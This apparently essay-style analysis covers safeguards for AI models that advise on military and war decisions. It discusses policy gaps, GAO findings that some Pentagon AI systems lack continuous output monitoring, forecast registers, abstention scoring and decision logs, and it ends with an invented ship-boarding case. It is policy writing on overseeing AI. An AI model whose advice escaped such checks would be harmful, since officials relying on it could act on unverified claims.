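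Some executive policy has gone further. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint promise that year. "Informing" could well include a machine's assessment of whether an attack is under way. But a later administration can replace a posture review without asking Congress, and an officer who passes on a machine's assessment without being able to check it would arguably satisfy the promise.

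For other weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive applies to weapons systems, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports. The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

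Statements between the United States and China are also about the final decision. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treated this as the same policy as section 1638. The Lima statement was political, so neither side has to prove that it is complying.

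The newest agreement is even vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in two different ways in one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover almost everything an army does, and the second only large attacks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Even the broader version would permit a boarding based on a chatbot's mistake, as long as a person gave the order.

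Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in its current form in 2015, requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain they are and separate evidence from assumptions. It also defines the terms they use for probability. "Likely" means a 55% to 80% chance, "very likely" means 80% to 95% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%.

An official whose decision depends on a probability threshold needs a number rather than one of those phrases. In the earlier example, a 4% risk of war justified sending mediators, but the directive's term for 4% is "almost no chance". The 80% needed for a pre-emptive strike in the same example is on the boundary between "likely" and "very likely". The directive also binds only intelligence agencies, so it doesn't help a diplomat who asks a chatbot directly.

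Congress is considering further rules in the next defence act. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, though Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed doing so in a separate bill. For other autonomous weapons and military AI, the draft would require a way for operators to intervene and records of how a system selected its targets. It also includes Senator Mark Kelly's provision on human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate's had not gone beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A week later, the Center for American Progress was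 still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

### The office that checks the Pentagon's AI

The Pentagon already has an office for what it calls responsible AI, but in February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

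The armed services are supposed to share problems in a working council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during those months, officials from four parts of the Defense Department had problems the council could have helped with. The council has met since then, but it has no charter, and the Government Accountability Office thinks it could stop meeting again. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

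GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and four hadn't identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The answers date from the summer of 2025, and ten systems can't represent 378 or more. Two of the complaints are still very relevant to machine advisors. The Marine Corps reported that tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified networks, where an advisor in a crisis would probably run. The Air Force reported that vendors' models weren't transparent about their data and algorithms.

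The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to act on staffing, but its AI officials doubted the office would fill its vacancies during its restructuring. In August 2025 the department had moved its chief AI officer down a level, to report to the under secretary for research. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, said the move lets the organisation work much more quickly. GAO's complaints are about checking AI, though, and the gain in speed may apply only to delivering it. The checks also matter more now, because the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for models without vendors' restrictions on lawful military use.

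### Scoring the advice

A register of forecasts is probably the easiest safeguard to start. Before a machine's forecast reaches an official, a program stores the exact question, the deadline, the probability and the version of the model. When the deadline passes, someone outside the team that bought the system scores both the forecast and a simple baseline. This keeps vendors and ministries from citing only their successes, and an outsider could check a claim like the one Rhombus Power makes about Ukraine.

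The intelligence agencies' prediction market ran on a classified network for about ten years, so secrecy doesn't make scoring impossible. Concern for reputation may be the larger obstacle, because a register of forecasts shows who was wrong. An office also needs about 50 of a model's 80% forecasts to tell whether they come true 80% of the time or only 65%. At two a week, collecting them takes about six months, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Running the old and new versions side by side on live questions would help, but the office would have to pay for both.

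The register has to record what the government did after each forecast, so that a warning that led to successful mediation isn't counted as a false alarm. Nobody can score a recommendation the way they score a forecast, but most recommendations rest on a forecast, such as "if we send the frigate, they will pull back within a week", and officials can require the machine to state that forecast.

Since a statistical model's average score mostly reflects wars already under way, buyers also need separate results for new wars and unfamiliar situations. Testers can give a language model an invented crisis, which can't be in its training data, or swap the names of the two countries in a real file and see whether the advice changes. This costs almost nothing, and Fitoussi's missile-battery test shows what it can uncover. Someone has to read the answers, because differences between the two states'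 alliances and doctrines can justify different advice. Testers could also plant false reports in the file and measure how far the model's estimate moves.

The Senate committee's draft would require tests in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and it assigns them to the Pentagon's operational test office. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Such tests can expose a bad system within weeks, but new wars are too rare for even a well-funded office to certify that a system will foresee the next one.

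### Letting a machine decline to answer

A language model will usually answer a question whether or not it has grounds to. Suppose an advisor answers 100 questions and gets ten wrong. If it declined the 20 it was least sure of, and six of the errors were among them, the error rate for the answers it gave would fall from 10% to 5%, but officials would lose 14 correct answers.

Developers can use scoring to encourage a model to decline when it is unsure. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 4, the model gains by answering only when it is more than 80% sure. A 99-point penalty raises that threshold to 99%. These are the same thresholds as for a strike, so the penalty should depend on what officials would do with the answer. Many tests give no more credit for declining than for a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

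A cruder method, which needs no retraining, is for staff to ask the model the same question five times and treat any disagreement among the answers as no answer. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, this rule would have withheld advice on 57% of escalation prompts, so an official would often get no advice during a crisis. The rule also can't catch bad advice that the model gives all five times.

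The main danger with conflict early-warning systems is that users may mistake a missing forecast for a forecast of peace. If VIEWS had too little data to make a forecast for a province, leaving it white on the map could suggest that it was peaceful. Hatching it in grey would prevent that misreading and might prompt someone to find out what is happening there.

### Marking which claims came from a machine

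Directive 203 already calls for analysts to describe their sources, but a chatbot is not a source in the way a satellite image or an informant is. A workable rule would require every claim supporting the use of force to link to a record that existed before the machine read it. A sentence with no such record would carry a mark, missing from the 2026 ship report, that shows which model produced it and who checked it.

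There is little evidence that labeling claims as machine-generated improves decisions. If other officers discount machines as the Israeli officers did, a label may lower trust in true and false claims alike. A link to the original record is better protection because it lets the reader check the claim.

Marks also lose their effect when they appear everywhere. Once a language model has polished most of the sentences in most reports, readers learn nothing from a notice that "AI assisted with this document." Analysts would do better to mark the two or three claims on which the decision depends, though someone must first identify those claims.

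### Confirmation and a judgment made in advance

Independent confirmation has the best record of these safeguards, because it ended the American missile alarms of 1979 and 1980. A second source adds nothing if it only repeats the first one's data, so officers have to trace both reports to their origins. For example, reports from two agencies count as one source if both agencies used the same chatbot on the same intercept.

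Confirmation takes time, and there may be no second source to confirm what a rival government intends. A rival can also make two real sources mislead in the same way, for example by moving empty trucks and talking about them on the radio.

Officials can protect their own judgment by taking a few minutes to write it down before they see the machine's, so that they notice any disagreement. The benefit is untested in a military setting, and the method could backfire, because overconfident officials may defend a bad estimate harder once they have written it down. To reduce that risk, another official could combine the two estimates.

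The language model should not see the official's estimate either, because in the tests by Tiwari and colleagues, models added less when they had seen an existing forecast. If a ministry records both estimates, it could learn after a year or two whether its officials or the model are more accurate, and in which kinds of case.

### Records, incident reports and limits

A decision log would store each question, the model's version, the documents it used, its answer, who read the answer and what they did. Without a log, investigators can't tell whether a model invented a claim or an analyst misread it. The Senate committee's draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

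Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots and air traffic controllers, who get some protection from penalties for reporting. A military system for reporting machine advisors' mistakes would need similar protection, since an analyst who expects punishment for relying on a chatbot will keep quiet about a near miss. It would also need to count correct answers so that an error rate could be calculated.

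Logs of machine advice pose a security risk that aviation logs don't. A complete record of what a government asked during a crisis would show a foreign spy what its leaders feared and what they had considered. Officials who dislike leaving such a record may use a chatbot on their own phones, which is worse. Outsiders would also rarely see the logs. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes this problem as an opaque technology inside an already secret part of government. Legislators with security clearances and inspectors general could review the logs despite the secrecy, if they have staff who understand the technology.

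Limiting the tasks a model may perform can keep some errors from spreading. Software permissions could let a model search manifests but stop it from issuing a document in the format of an intelligence report or sending anything to a ship. The proposed ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions is one such limit. These limits are simple to state and audit, but the tasks overlap. If a model lists four options for dealing with a suspicious ship and leaves out an inspection at the next port, it has partly made the choice. Officials can guard against this by listing their own options before asking the model.

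### Responsibility for going to war

Most legal writing on military AI concerns weapons on the battlefield. A smaller body of work covers what happens when machines inform the decision to go to war.

International law allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments accept that this includes an imminent one. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2019), by Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray, examines how governments might use predictions to judge whether an attack is imminent. An 85% chance of attack within a year doesn't by itself make the attack imminent, or make force necessary if diplomacy might still work. A government would also have to defend its decision to allies and to the UN Security Council, which is difficult if nobody can explain how the model produced that figure.

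Toni Erskine, a political theorist at the Australian National University, worries more about how such systems affect the people who use them. In *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), Erskine argues that leaders may come to treat a machine as if it could bear responsibility, and so feel less responsible themselves. Confident predictions may also make a preventive war look permissible when the threat is only a forecast. Experiments have not tested either effect on leaders deciding about war. Decision logs offer some protection against the first effect if the decision-maker must record the reasons and can't give "the model recommended it" as one.

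### The case for wider use

People make terrible mistakes without AI. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew wrongly reported that it was descending towards them.

AI could also reduce the number of false alarms that people have to judge. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reject false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or spot a faulty sensor from unusual readings. If such a filter had removed 90% of the false detections of 1979, duty officers would have held about eight conferences instead of 78. In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026)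 argues that AI could help officials understand how a nuclear crisis might escalate, but that no responsible state can leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a computer.

Then there is delay. Let p be the chance that a threat is real, D the extra loss if it is real and officials wait, H the harm of acting on a false report, and c the share of false reports that a check would catch. Waiting for the check is worthwhile if

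(1 − p) × c × H > p × D

Suppose a mistaken boarding does 80 units of harm, a check catches 80% of false reports, and the ship is easy to follow, so waiting does only 5 units of harm if the report is true. Even officers who are 90% sure of the report should wait, because the check prevents 6.4 units of harm on average and the delay causes 4.5. If a missile is seconds from the ship, waiting may lead to 200 deaths, and the officers should act without the check. Navies already accept this, and have defensive guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. In *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* (2024), Deeks considers whether governments might go further and let a machine begin hostilities, for instance in response to a cyberattack too fast for officials to answer.

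The argument from speed is convincing for incoming missiles but much weaker for crises. Governments rarely have to make diplomatic decisions within seconds, and the formula usually favours waiting when they can watch the threat in the meantime. Fast systems also make mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later said that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews were trained to trust it.

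Nobody can measure how often a false-alarm filter would discard a real attack. Engineers can test it on missile trials and simulations, but an enemy may attack with a new missile or in an unexpected way. If both sides decide faster to keep up with each other, neither gains time.

Human error is a weak argument for machine advisors until someone compares how people perform with and without the machine on the same cases. An official who does badly on a two-minute survey may do well after a day with colleagues and the files. A model used at 50 command posts can also make the same mistake at all of them on the same night, while people tend to make different mistakes from one another.

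### An invented boarding

A frigate is following a cargo ship that will reach a port under an arms embargo in 30 hours. Given the ship's manifest, a language model estimates a 90% chance that six crates listed as pump parts contain missile guidance units. The navy's commanders consider a mistaken boarding four times as bad as a correct one is good, so they want to be at least 80% sure before boarding by force. Based on the model's estimate alone, they would board.

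The register shows that over the past year the model put the chance of weapons parts at about 90% for each of 40 cargoes, but inspectors found them in only ten of the 25 they opened (40%). Nobody learned what was in the other 15, so the true share for all 40 could be from 25% to 63%. Those 40 manifests were all in English, while the current one is in Turkish, and the model's test results for Turkish are poor.

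Staff ask the model the question five more times. It answers guidance units three times and pumps twice, so under the navy's rules its answer becomes "undetermined", and the officers receive the line from the manifest instead of a verdict. A cargo specialist who has not seen the answers reads the line and writes down 20%. The draft report links the ship's route to port records and marks the claim about guidance units as the model's reading. The model is not allowed to issue the report itself.

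In peacetime, a navy generally needs the consent of the country where a ship is registered to board it on the high seas, so lawyers are already contacting that government. Officers also ask the port of loading for its X-ray scans, which arrive nine hours later and show what look like pumps. If 95% of real pumps and 10% of disguised guidance units would produce such a scan, the specialist's 20% estimate for guidance units falls to just under 3%. The frigate keeps its distance. The navy later finds four earlier false alarms about the same manufacturer's pumps in the log and warns other ships about them.

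All this has taken several people most of a working day. A navy that receives hundreds of such reports a year could not do it for every report, but it could whenever someone proposes to use force.

If the ship had been two hours from port, the scans would have come too late. The specialist's 20% would still have been far below 80%, because a deadline adds no evidence about what is in the crates. The navy could have let the ship dock and tried to follow the cargo on land.

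The safeguards can also fail. If smugglers swapped the pumps for guidance units after the scan, the model's first answer was right and the units reach their buyer. The navy might never find out, and the register would then list the cargo as unresolved.
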